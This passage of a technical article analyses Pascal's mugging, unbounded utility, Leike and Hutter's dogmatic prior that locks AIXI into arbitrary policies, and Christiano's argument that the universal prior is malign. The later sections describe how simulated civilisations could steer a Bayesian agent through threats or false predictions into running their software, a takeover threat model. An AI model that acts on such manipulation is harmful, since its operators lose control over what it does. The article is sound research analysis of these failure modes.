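Pascal has a better defence earlier in the dialogue, where he says there may be one chance in a thousand that the mugger would bring him 100 livres, but that 20,000 is much less likely. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, remarks that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. It would protect Pascal if each doubling of the promised reward at least halved his credence. A universal prior doesn't behave that way, because a number can become vastly larger while its description grows by only a few bits.

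### Sums that have no answer

Yudkowsky had discussed a version of the problem in 2006 with the mathematician Peter de Blanc, who then showed that it can arise without a mugger. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an environment that turns each input number into an output number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and gives positive weight to every computable function that fits the results. Some computable function gives a lower bound on these weights. The agent's utility depends on the output and is computable but unbounded.

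The proof picks an input that the agent hasn't tried. Let $B(n)$ be the largest output that any of the first $n$ programs produces on it, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function stays above $B$ forever. Each program that sets a record can serve to build a hypothesis that reproduces all the past results and then, on the new input, gives an output whose utility has a size of at least $B(n)$. The weights of these hypotheses can't shrink faster than $1/q(n)$ for some computable function $q$. But $B(n)$ is at least as large as $q(n)$ again and again, and each time

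$$\text{weight}\times|\text{utility}|\;\ge\;\frac{1}{q(n)}\cdot B(n)\;\ge\;1.$$

An infinite sum can't converge if infinitely many of its terms have size 1 or more, so the expected utility of the untried input has no finite value. Since a bounded utility function always has a finite expected value, a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities under such a prior if and only if it is bounded.

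*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, with a utility that depends on everything it perceives. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit, expected utility is minus infinity or undefined, and if utility has neither limit, expected utility is always undefined. More experience doesn't change this, because the proof needs only deterministic environments that have correctly predicted every observation so far, and under Bayes' rule each of these has at least as much weight as it started with.

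This failure differs from giving in to the mugger. An agent that considers only his threat will pay, but one that also counts every other computable threat and promise gets no usable expected utility for paying or refusing, so it has no reason to prefer either.

### Putting a limit on utility

De Blanc lists several ways to try to keep expected utilities from diverging. An agent could care about something other than its own perceptions, although its expected utilities might still diverge. It could also have a utility function that no computer can calculate, or consider fewer environments. He suggests that the simplest option may be a bounded utility function, which guarantees finite sums. AIXI already has a bounded utility function because its rewards are discounted.

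Changing the prior would not remove the whole difficulty. Christiano (2022), in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without mentioning computability. Suppose there is an endless list of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last, measured from some baseline. A coin toss between the baseline and the next outcome is then always better than getting the current outcome for certain. Consider a lottery that gives the baseline with probability 1/2, the first outcome with probability 1/4, the second with 1/8, and so on. If we replace every prize with the corresponding coin toss, every part of the lottery improves but the overall probabilities stay the same, so the lottery is better than itself. Christiano says that rejecting unbounded utility is by far the easiest escape, but adds that this is "just a statement about our preferences", and it isn't clear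 that people can reject their preferences because the mathematics is awkward.

A bounded utility also leads to choices that many people would find strange. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than a one in $10^{21}$ chance of working. Someone with bounded utility can stop in time, but only by refusing a tenfold increase in the prize because its probability falls by 0.1%. At some point, even an arbitrarily large increase won't make up for that fall.

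Bounded value can also make a decision depend on unrelated, distant events. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, total value may already be close to its upper limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would hardly count. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower limit, because each additional year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad than the one before. But an agent needs a lower limit to resist a mugger who threatens harm instead of promising rewards.

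Where the limit is set also matters. Suppose Bostrom's Pascal could gain at most the equivalent of a million happy days, or about 2,700 years. He would refuse the offer, since a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of a million days is worth almost nothing. But a mugger whom he believed with a probability of one in 100,000 could still get the wallet by promising the maximum, because Pascal would expect to gain ten days for the one he gave up. Lowering the limit would protect him from more muggers but also make him indifferent to more goods that he could actually obtain.

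Another proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas object that the result then depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Ten years of happy life can be counted as one likely outcome or as many slightly different ones, each with a probability below the cutoff.

Neither remedy would help the agent with the unknown option. The agent's utility is already bounded, since it can never get more than 100 in total, yet a fatal hypothesis with a weight of 0.2% still makes it miss half of what it could have received. If it ignored every hypothesis with a weight below 1%, it would discard both the fatal one and the good one. It would then be certain that the unknown option yields 0.49 and would stay with the option that yields 0.5.

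## AIXI with a prior that punishes every deviation

A universal prior must give every environment on its list some weight, but the definition doesn't fix how much. Leike and Hutter used this freedom to construct a universal prior that keeps AIXI on almost any policy they choose. Their hypothesis that every deviation from the policy is punished can have 99% or more of the belief, whereas the fatal hypothesis about the unknown option needed only 0.2%. They call this prior *dogmatic* because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology. Their Theorem 7 shows that AIXI follows the chosen policy as long as it expects that policy to earn more than some small amount of reward.

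### Building the prior

Take any universal mixture $\xi$ and any policy $\pi$ that a computer can carry out. Let $e_{1:t}$ stand for the observations and rewards of the first $t$ steps, and $a_{1:t}$ for the agent's actions. Given those actions, the forbidding hypothesis $\nu$ assigns the probability

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\begin{cases}\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) & \text{if every action so far agrees with }\pi,\\[2pt] \xi(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k}) & \text{if the first deviation came at step }k\text{ and every}\\ & \text{observation and reward from }k\text{ on is }0,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

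Before any deviation, $\nu$ makes the same predictions as $\xi$. From the first deviation on, it assigns probability 1 to a blank observation and reward 0 at every step, whatever the agent does.

Because $\nu$ copies the whole mixture and not one particular environment, it also learns as the mixture learns.

A universal prior already includes $\nu$. It includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, even if the program cannot bound the error. The mixture $\xi$ meets this condition. Since $\pi$ is computable, a program can also check whether each action follows $\pi$, so $\nu$ meets the condition too.

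Leike and Hutter then choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and form a new mixture:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The two weights add up to only a little more than one half, which is allowed because the definition requires only that prior weights sum to at most 1. Every environment on the original list keeps at least $\varepsilon/2$ times its old weight, so the new mixture is still universal and still includes the true environment if the original list did.

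### Why AIXI obeys

As long as the agent follows $\pi$, any history $h$ has the same probability under $\nu$ and $\xi$, so the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

$$w(\nu\mid h)=\frac{\frac12\,\xi(h)}{\frac12\,\xi(h)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is 0.9901, at the first step and at the millionth. The original mixture has the other 0.0099.

Following $\pi$ has the same value under $\nu$ and $\xi$, so in the new mixture it is worth exactly what $\xi$ takes it to be worth, $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$. A deviation is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$. Its value in the new mixture is at most

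$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1\;<\;\varepsilon .$$

So whenever $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent values every deviation at 0.0099 or less, even one that is certain under $\xi$ to earn the highest reward forever, so it will keep following a policy worth 0.02. This matches the threshold for a choice between two options, where the disaster hypothesis needs a weight of 0.99 to block a deviation worth 1 in favour of a policy worth 0.01.

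The agent may deviate if it comes to expect $\varepsilon$ or less from $\pi$, since it then has little left to lose. A run of bad luck could cause this even under a decent policy. One deviation is enough to end the influence of $\nu$. If the agent then receives any reward above 0, the weight of $\nu$ falls permanently to zero, because $\nu$ gave that outcome probability zero. If the agent gets a blank observation and reward 0, the weight of $\nu$ rises, but $\nu$ now predicts reward 0 for every action, so the agent chooses by $\xi$ alone.

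### A punishing twin for every environment

The proof assumes that the list of environments contains its own mixture, which isn't true of many lists. Leike therefore gave a second version in his thesis (Theorem 5.5), which adds a twin for each environment, identical except that any deviation from $\pi$ leads to hell. The new prior gives each original a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its old weight and gives the rest to its twin.

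Suppose an agent gives 70% of its belief to one environment and 30% to another, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The first environment then has a weight of 0.007 and its twin 0.693, while the second has 0.003 and its twin 0.297. The agent then observes something ten times as likely in the second environment as in the first. The first pair falls to about 19% of the belief and the second rises to about 81%. The agent has learned which pair is more likely, but the twin still has 99% of the weight within each pair, and therefore the twins have 99% overall.

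This version requires only that the list of hypotheses include the twins. Leike and Hutter had already noted that their result is not specific to AIXI. Anyone who can reweight the prior freely can steer any Bayesian agent in the same way, provided its hypotheses describe environments that react to its actions.

### What the rigged machine costs in bits

A universal prior can also come from program lengths on a universal machine, so changing the weights corresponds to changing the machine. One can compare two machines by counting the extra bits, called the *compiler*, that a program written for one needs to run on the other. Leike and Hutter give upper limits on this number for the dogmatic prior and for another bad prior, the *indifference prior*, which concerns an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps.

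| | Dogmatic prior | Indifference prior |
|---|---|---|
| Running the original machine on the rigged one | $-\log_2\varepsilon$, rounded up | $m$ |
| Running the rigged machine on the original one | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)$ + constant | $K(U)+K(m)$ + constant |

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for the original machine on itself, and the other terms are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the policy, $\varepsilon$ and the lifetime.

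For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the rigged machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the original, so a program of 1,000 bits becomes one of 1,007. For an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, it needs 20. The number of extra bits the original machine needs to run the rigged one depends mostly on the policy. "Always do nothing" takes few bits to describe, while a policy that plays a particular style of chess might take thousands. On the original machine, a forbidding hypothesis that protects such a complex policy would have almost no weight. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the rigged machine gives it nearly all the weight, yet reduces the weight of every other environment only by a factor of about a hundred.

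The indifference prior is easier to spot. Its machine treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a key that scrambles the agent's actions before the environment receives them. Averaging over all keys, the agent expects the same outcomes whatever it does, so every policy looks equally good to it. The prior is easier to spot because this machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, which is conspicuous if the agent lives for a million steps. A rule against machines without short programs would exclude it but would still allow a 7-bit dogmatic prior.

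### Imitating other policies

Leike and Hutter show in Corollary 8 that for any computable policy $\pi$, there is a universal prior under which AIXI does almost as well, or as badly, as $\pi$ in every environment. The proof uses discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 459 steps carry about 99% of the total weight, so an agent that copies $\pi$ for 459 steps has a value within 0.01 of $\pi$'s in every environment. To hold AIXI to $\pi$ for that long, $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than the lowest value that $\xi$ assigns to $\pi$ after any history of up to 459 steps. A suitable $\varepsilon$ exists because there are finitely many such histories and the value is positive after each one. But it may be far smaller than 0.01, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a longer compiler.

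If the agent has a fixed lifetime, the policy doesn't have to be computable, because a finite table can store all the actions the agent will ever take. So for every policy, there is a universal prior under which it is the only optimal one (Corollary 9).

These results also affect a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

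$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior as the agent. If the priors differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum (Corollary 13). An agent that tries to minimize its reward gets the lowest score. A computable policy can score almost as low by storing that agent's first few hundred actions, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate the computable policy.

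One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the prior used to measure intelligence. If that prior gives nearly all its weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to the highest reward forever, AIXI scores almost 0 while policies with a different first action score almost 1. With a suitable prior, "do nothing" scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. AIXI does best on average under its own prior, which is no evidence that the prior is good.

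Another of AIXI's optimality properties turned out to be trivial. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy has it. For any policy and any rival, the list contains an environment that, from the first point where the two differ, rewards the original policy forever and punishes the rival forever.

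### Predicting a third of the bits

Suppose the agent guesses the next bit of a sequence at each step and gets reward 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Let $\pi$ be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. It earns a third of a point per step on average, while guessing by coin toss would earn half a point. But a third is still far above an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, so a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following $\pi$.

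The agent can tell from the reward after each guess what the bit was, and it becomes very good at predicting which of its guesses will fail. It still makes those guesses because it believes that a different guess would very probably end all future reward. The forbidding hypothesis can have this effect with a weight below 99%. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, its weight is about 77%, and the rigged machine needs 2 extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

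The same construction can keep an agent pulling any slot machine lever that pays something on average, even if another lever pays far more. It can also keep an agent going round any loop of states that gives it some expected reward.

The same rigged prior would barely affect a pure predictor's accuracy. The new mixture gives every stream at least $\varepsilon/2$ times the probability that the old one did, so its total log loss can be higher by at most $\ln(2/\varepsilon)$, however long the stream. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 5.3, and the limit on wrong votes rises by fewer than 8. Results like this, which show that changing the universal machine raises a predictor's total loss by at most a constant, are called *invariance theorems*.

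The dogmatic prior leaves the value of $\pi$ unchanged and multiplies the value of every deviation by about 0.01 or less. Because the agent chooses by comparing actions, a constant factor on one side can reverse its choice. The agent then collects no evidence about the deviation, so the reversal can last. In the guessing task, the agent loses two thirds of a point per step compared with a perfect predictor, or about 667 points in 1,000 steps. No constant bounds a loss that keeps growing, so there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

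### Agents that escape

Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward, because it is then "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". This depends on the task as well as the short horizon. When $\pi$ prescribes a guess that the agent knows to be wrong, obeying gives reward 0, and hell can't give less than that in one step. Once the agent puts the chance that the prescribed guess is right below about 1%, the small chance of a reward for the other guess outweighs it. The agent then deviates and earns a point, which refutes $\nu$.

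A short horizon does not always protect the agent, because in this construction the punishment starts at the same step as the deviation. If a lever gives a reward of 0.3 every time, even an agent that looks only one step ahead stays with the lever, since it expects at most 0.0099 from deviating.

Some agents with long horizons also avoid this problem. In a *Markov decision process*, what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. Such a process is *ergodic* if the agent can get from any state to any other. If every hypothesis on the agent's list is an ergodic process with finitely many states, none of them contains a hell. A theorem in Hutter's 2005 book shows that a Bayesian agent with such a list learns to act optimally if its effective horizon grows without limit. Leike explains that exploring such an environment to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of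 steps, and as the horizon grows, those steps take up a share of the future the agent cares about that shrinks toward zero.

Leike warns that a dogmatic prior can still lock the agent in if the horizon stays bounded. A hypothesis could predict that a deviation brings 459 steps without reward and then a return to normal. This environment can be ergodic, but with a discount factor of 0.99 those steps carry about 99% of the remaining weight, so the punishment is almost as bad as hell, where reward never returns. An agent that weights the reward at step $t$ by $1/t^2$ has much less reason to fear the test once it is 100,000 steps old, because the same 459 steps then carry less than half a percent of the remaining weight.

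An agent with only ergodic hypotheses rules out hell, but it also rules out every real trap, so it could not represent the cliff that destroys Leike's robot.

### Death as a forbidding hypothesis

A program on the universal list may stop producing output, and the probabilities it gives to the next observation then add up to less than 1. No general procedure can tell which programs will stop, so they can't all be removed from the list. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, after which it observes nothing and takes no more actions. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, death is equivalent to entering a state with reward 0 forever.

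When rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is as bad for the agent as hell, because both have value 0. A forbidding hypothesis therefore doesn't need to include an explicit punishment. A program that stops when the agent deviates from $\pi$ also gives every deviation a value of 0.

The equivalence depends on the scale of the rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but death still counts as 0, which is the highest possible reward on a scale from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment will, under certain conditions, seek death on this scale. For a learning agent, the prediction that the program stops after a deviation would become a reason to deviate. A hypothesis that explicitly predicts the lowest reward forever would still deter the agent.

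"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" also shows that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes falls to zero over time, whatever the true risk, because an agent that is still observing has survived every step so far. In the paper's words, "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal," since its estimate for paths it doesn't take can stay high.

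### A dogmatic agent in a small maze

Aslanides tested a dogmatic prior in AIXIjs, the software that accompanies his thesis. It runs simplified versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. The agents move through mazes, which Aslanides, Leike and Hutter describe in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. An agent starts in the top left corner, loses 1 point for walking over an empty square and 10 for bumping into a wall, and has a fixed chance of gaining 100 points whenever it stands on a dispenser, which looks like any empty square. By default, the experiments in the thesis use a grid of 10 by 10 squares with one dispenser that gives the reward 75% of the time. The agent plans six steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99, and a run lasts 200 steps.

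Aslanides built the dogmatic prior from hypotheses and weights that made the agent believe the squares next to it were very probably traps. The agent would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap, but only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner. The maze contained no traps, yet the agent sat in its corner for the whole run and never collected a positive reward. An agent on the dispenser would have gained 75 points per step on average.

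Aslanides left out the plot because the demonstration was so dull. He describes the probability of a trap only as high but less than 1, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how low that probability could be and still stop the agent from exploring. The threshold depends on how much the agent expects to gain by exploring if the maze is safe. Over six undiscounted steps, the agent loses 30 points in a trap and 6 by waiting. If it expected to earn 20 points more by exploring a safe maze than by waiting (an invented figure), a trap probability above about 45% would keep it in the corner.

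### Is the prior too artificial to matter?

One can object that nobody would choose such a prior by accident. Leike and Hutter agree that the machine behind it should count as unnatural, and hope their examples will help in the search for a natural one. That search has been difficult. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for a distribution over universal machines that would stay unchanged under random moves from one machine to another, where the probability of each move depends on the lengths of the compilers. Such a distribution would have shown which machines deserve the most weight, but none exists.

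Another idea is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from some reference machine. Leike and Hutter reply that this shifts the problem to the choice of the reference machine. The restriction would also admit dogmatic priors that protect simple policies, because the machines that produce those priors have short compilers in both directions.

A natural machine would not guarantee enough exploration either. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau proved that under every universal prior there are computable environments in which AIXI never learns to act optimally. Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 each time, and the other starts a long walk without reward that takes up nearly all of the agent's effective horizon. If the agent kept taking the walk, it would come to expect almost no reward each time it set out. But it always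 gives this environment at least its prior weight, so it always expects at least a fixed amount from the action that pays 1/2, and at some point it must stop walking. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterward the walk leads to the highest reward. There the agent also stops walking, so it keeps collecting 1/2 and never discovers the higher reward.

Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*. It doesn't require a threat of hell, and the agent settles on a policy with reasonably high reward. A dogmatic prior, by contrast, can keep the agent on a policy that is nearly worthless.

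*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, coauthored by Hutter, extends the theory of AIXI to agents that model a universe containing themselves and predict their own actions as well as their observations. If the true universe is among those they consider, their predictions converge to the truth, and a group of such agents approaches a state in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, so a dogmatic belief could survive in these agents too.

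The objection does count against the 99% figure. Theorem 7 proves that universality alone doesn't protect an agent, but it gives no estimate of how much weight hypotheses that punish deviation have when nobody has rigged the machine. A punishing twin that is ten bits longer than the original has only about a thousandth of its weight, although other programs may punish the same deviation and add to the total.

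## Simulated agents in the universal prior

A program that copies the true environment and adds a punishment clause is normally longer than a program for the true environment alone, so it starts with less weight under an unrigged universal prior. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that a very different program could make the same predictions and be shorter than the true one. It would simulate a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves and chooses the program's output. If the inhabitants wanted to influence whoever relies on the prior, the program would be a malign hypothesis. It would also be a forbidding hypothesis if they punished an agent for deviating from a policy that suits them.

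### Why the shortest program might take a detour

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) explains the argument by starting with a joke programming language. It works like Python, except that programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program. So the shortest way to write almost anything in the joke language is to type exec the long way and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. If the joke language had a safety feature that Python lacks, the shortest programs would all avoid it.

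The shortest program for a stream of data may be similarly indirect. Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict what a woman will type next. One program simulates the woman and her room. Another simulates the universe from its beginning and then picks out her keyboard. The second program does far more computation, which the prior doesn't penalise, and it may well be shorter because the early universe was simpler than her room is now. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what she types. Xu argues that this program could be the shortest of all if their universe is simpler than ours.

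### What the inhabitants would have to do

Christiano's argument asks a good deal of the inhabitants:

1. A very short program produces a universe with simple laws, and life evolves there. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can already produce universes rich enough for this.
2. The inhabitants spread until they control much of their universe, and they work out its laws and starting state.
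3. They realise that their universe has a short program, so that events in it affect the universal prior. They also work out which places a short program would most likely take its output from. In a grid of cells that starts with a single live cell, that cell is an obvious candidate.
4. They look for civilisations elsewhere that use the universal prior to make important decisions. In the places they have found, they write the data that one of these users is going to see.
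5. Once the program has predicted that user's data for long enough to gain weight, they write something false that serves their purposes.

The program contains only a universe and a rule for reading its output, and the universe's inhabitants think of this plan themselves. Xu uses this to answer the objection that a program which predicts correctly for a while and then turns malign must be longer than one that always predicts correctly. The objection does hold for a punishing twin, because someone has to write the punishment into it.

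To steer an agent rather than just a predictor, the inhabitants must also see what the agent does. AIXI's environment programs take its actions as input, so the program that simulates the inhabitants' universe has to specify where in that universe the actions appear. The inhabitants can then make the rewards they write depend on the agent's behaviour. The true program likewise has to specify how the actions affect the real world.

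The universal prior contains every program, so it contains programs like this if they exist. The steps themselves are conjectures. In response to doubts about the inhabitants' motives, Christiano argues that if only one civilisation in a thousand would adopt the plan, that adds only 10 bits to the description.

### The cost of finding the camera

Suppose someone uses the prior to predict the data from a particular camera. Besides the laws of physics, the true program must specify where in the universe to read data, when to start, and how to turn physical states into bits. The prior doesn't favour a camera on an inhabited planet over a point inside a star.

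The inhabitants of the other universe also need a place for their output, and the program can specify whichever place is easiest to describe among those they can control. If one data stream in a quadrillion feeds an important decision, they save about 50 bits by targeting only those streams. The program doesn't have to define an important decision, because the inhabitants can recognise one.

Critics reply that an honest program could use the same shortcut, by finding a stream that somebody is using for an important prediction and outputting that. But it would need a definition of "important", and of the particular prior in use, that takes very few bits. The main dispute is whether such a definition is shorter than a program that evolves a civilisation. The invented figures below illustrate how much depends on the answer.

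| Part of the description | True program (bits) | Malign program (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the universe | 300 | 300 |
| Where to read the data | 100 | 40 |
| Inhabitants adopt the plan (1 chance in 1,000) | – | 10 |
| They aim at this camera (1 chance in a trillion) | – | 40 |
| Total | 400 | 390 |

If the place that the inhabitants control takes 40 bits to describe, the malign program is 10 bits shorter than the true one, so it has about 1,000 times the weight and can block almost any improvement. If the place takes 60 bits, the malign program is 10 bits longer, so it has about a thousandth of the weight and can block only improvements smaller than about 0.1%. Both lengths are guesses, and nobody has estimated any of the real figures to within 20 bits.

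Xu guesses that a simple universe, its starting pattern and the rule for reading it would take roughly 16 bytes to specify, and he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, which programmers have written in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern of 8 by 8 cells and 2 bytes for the reading rule. He doesn't name a pattern of that size from which intelligent life evolves, and he says he is no expert. He guesses that singling out one important decision that someone makes with one version of the prior would take at least a million bytes.

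He also estimates that perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the inhabitants, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. If they target only the important decisions in those universes, they can concentrate their predictions by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

No general procedure can find the length of the shortest program for a given output, so nobody can calculate these weights exactly. Someone could still prove a lower bound on the weight of malign hypotheses by writing down a short program whose inhabitants carry out the plan, but nobody has done so.

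Christiano also argues that the malign share of the belief should persist as data arrive. Suppose the inhabitants output a stream chosen at random from all those used in important decisions, favouring the most important. No other forecasting rule has a better average log score on those streams, so on average the evidence doesn't count against the inhabitants. The argument assumes that they control the output and know what the streams will contain.

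### Two ways to use the weight

Suppose the inhabitants want a laboratory to run a piece of software, perhaps one that contains copies of themselves. They could predict that running the software will cure a disease. The laboratory runs it, no cure appears, and the malign program loses weight. This is an on-policy error, so it counts towards the limited total that the bounds allow. But this one error may be enough for the inhabitants to get what they want if nobody can switch the software off.

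The simulated agents could instead predict disaster if the laboratory runs any software other than theirs, and predict accurately what will happen if it runs theirs. If the laboratory leaves the choice to a Bayesian agent and the threat has enough weight, the agent runs their software. Everything the malign program predicted about that choice then comes true, so the threat uses up none of the error allowance and is just as effective the next day.

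The simulated inhabitants can't bluff AIXI. To evaluate a deviation, AIXI works out what each program would output after that action, so the threat affects AIXI's choice only if the inhabitants really would respond with reward 0. But carrying it out takes them very little effort, since they only have to write zeros.

According to one comment below *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a threat may stay credible for longer than a promise because the evidence against it might appear only off-policy. According to a reply, a broken promise can also come to light too late. The agent may have to hand over all its power before it receives the reward, and by the time it discovers the deception, it can no longer change course. Promises are therefore more dangerous than they would be if the agent could always try a tempting action and learn from the result, although each promise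 still has to work the first time.

The commenters also disagreed about what hypotheses the cut-down predictor would use, which considers only programs below a certain length and running time. A critic notes that a limit on running time usually rules out the true description of our universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation. If the predictor still worked, it would be only because its search had found some other program that predicts well, and that program might have goals. The defender would accept any computable predictor that works, and trusts the error bounds to guarantee that this one does. The critic offers perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the bounds exclude programs with goals.

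For threats, they can't, because they cover only forecasts of data that arrive.

### Adversaria

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth, who had long doubted the argument, calls the two universes Predictoria and Adversaria. People in Predictoria use the universal prior, and a civilisation in Adversaria wants to influence them. That civilisation runs many simulations of simple universes from the point of view of important decision makers, and interferes just after the important decisions. If the decision makers in Predictoria think they may be in one of these simulations, and can guess which choices the simulators would punish, they may change what they do, even if nobody interferes with the real Predictoria.

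Wyeth quotes an argument by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on decision theory, that such simulations need not be more complex than the real thing. Suppose both universes have the same laws of physics $P$ but different starting conditions, $I_P$ and $I_A$. The shortest descriptions of the real planet and of one simulated copy then have lengths of about

$$K(P)+K(I_P\mid P)+K(\text{planet}\mid\ldots)\quad\text{and}\quad K(P)+K(I_A\mid P)+K(\text{copy}\mid\ldots).$$

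Here $K(x\mid y)$ is the number of extra bits needed to describe $x$ once $y$ is known. Adversaria's technology and plans develop from its starting conditions, so they add nothing to the second sum. Wei Dai concludes that each copy has about the same weight as the original. If Adversaria can run a trillion copies, together they far outweigh the original.

One comment disputes that the number of copies matters this much. Specifying one copy among a trillion takes about 40 extra bits, which cuts its weight to about a trillionth. All trillion copies together therefore have about the same weight as a single copy that didn't need those extra bits. Wei Dai's conclusion requires copies that are each nearly as easy to locate as the real planet, and whether they would be depends on unknown details of Adversaria.

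Experience may not reassure people in Predictoria. Every day without interference refutes the simulations in which Adversaria would have interfered that day, but Wei Dai argues that Adversaria can stop a simulation soon after interfering and use the computer for a new one, which starts from an untouched copy. Some simulations therefore always match the uneventful history so far.

Wyeth replies that such a hypothesis must also specify when the interference comes. Few important moments can have short descriptions. Fewer than $2^{20}$ moments, or about a million, have a description shorter than 20 bits, so at most about one in a million of the first trillion seconds can be that simple. Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that nobody will interfere. But the complexity of the moments grows very slowly, and Wyeth concedes that fear of Adversaria could affect behaviour for many years,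 especially around important decisions.

This reassurance works best against simulators who interfere regardless of what Predictoria does. If they interfere only after disobedience, the hypothesis doesn't have to specify a moment in advance. An obedient agent then sees the same uneventful history whether or not the simulators exist, so as long as it obeys, it never gets evidence against the hypothesis. The scarcity of simple moments can still reduce the number of later decisions that the simulators care to control.

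Wyeth lists other obstacles. Life has to evolve in Adversaria fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take many bits. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about other universes and have a lot of computing power to spare. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators who want something else.

Threats from rival programs can offset one another. If one program punishes an agent for acting and another with equal prior weight punishes it equally for not acting, both options lose the same fraction of their value and the agent chooses as it would have without them. Xu doubts that the weights would match this closely. Weight falls exponentially with program length, so a civilisation whose program is five bits shorter than its rival's has 32 times the weight. If 100 civilisations were evenly matched, each could try to steer the agent with a probability of only 1%, so that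 they rarely interfered with each other.

Wyeth's verdict is that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

### Decisions without feedback

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the argument conflicts with the error bounds in most settings. He points out that, given enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in every world a computer could generate, so simulated agents can't keep any influence in the long run. This guarantee doesn't cover worlds that react to the predictor's output, because no computer can produce that output. In one of his examples, AIXI's future data depend on its present actions, so he concludes that the guarantee fails and a takeover by simulated agents becomes possible.

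That slightly overstates the failure. As long as the true environment is among its hypotheses, AIXI loses the bound only for forecasts about actions it doesn't take, but that is enough for a threat to deter it from those actions.

Wentworth infers that malign hypotheses are part of a known problem, which is that the universal prior works badly in worlds that contain the predictor. He expects that a better theory of such worlds would remove the malign hypotheses too. A reply to him argues that malign hypotheses can succeed even in a world that does not react to predictions, provided that users never learn how some important decisions turned out and the simulated agents can recognise those decisions. The agents can then give false forecasts about those decisions and predict accurately everywhere else.

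Wentworth liked this framing, but he thinks the timing of the feedback isn't central. If the designers can tell which answer is right in every class of case that a malign hypothesis might single out, they can train the predictor on examples before they rely on it. The reply is that they also have to find those cases in advance. Otherwise the first such case could be a catastrophe, even if everyone agrees afterwards about the right answer.

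If a historian asks a predictor what would have followed from a treaty that nobody signed, no later event can show whether the answer is right. An agent could test a forbidding hypothesis by acting differently, so it lacks feedback only because of its own choice.

### Can anyone inside a program work out what the prior will do?

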